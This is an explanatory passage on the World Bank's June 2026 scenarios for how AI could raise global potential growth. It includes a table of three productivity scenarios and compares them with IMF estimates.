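The World Bank's June 2026 box on AI and global growth does not estimate how much AI investment currently contributes to growth. Its scenarios are about potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation, and cover only AI's effect on productivity. The World Bank expects global potential growth to average about 2.2% a year in the 2020s, down from 3.6% in the 2000s.

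Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity range from about 0.07 percentage point a year to around 1 point, and most are for rich countries. The World Bank adds the midpoint of the literature, a more optimistic figure and a repeat of the fastest decade of productivity growth on record to a baseline of 0.8% a year:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Potential growth, if otherwise 2.2% | World output in 2039, compared with baseline |
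|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the literature | 0.6 point | 2.8% | 9% higher |
| Optimistic | 1 point | 3.2% | 15% higher |
| Transformative | 1.9 points | 4.1% | 30% higher |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic from the World Bank's assumptions, with the gains running from 2026 through 2039. Most of the American studies assume a single boost spread over about ten years, so extending the same yearly gain to 14 years gives a larger total than those studies support. The scenarios also assume that poor countries gain as much as rich ones, which the World Bank calls especially optimistic. It treats the results as upper bounds.

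The 0.6 point is an assumption about productivity, not a measure of AI's contribution to growth in 2026, although the assumed gains begin that year. According to the same box, fewer than a fifth of American companies were using AI.

The IMF's productivity figures fall near both ends of the range. Georgieva's figure of half a percentage point a year is close to the World Bank's lowest scenario, while the gain in the IMF's October 2025 scenario was 0.8% over ten years, or 0.08 percentage point a year, close to the most cautious study. These estimates differ over how many tasks AI will improve, how quickly companies will adopt it and whether the gains will continue.
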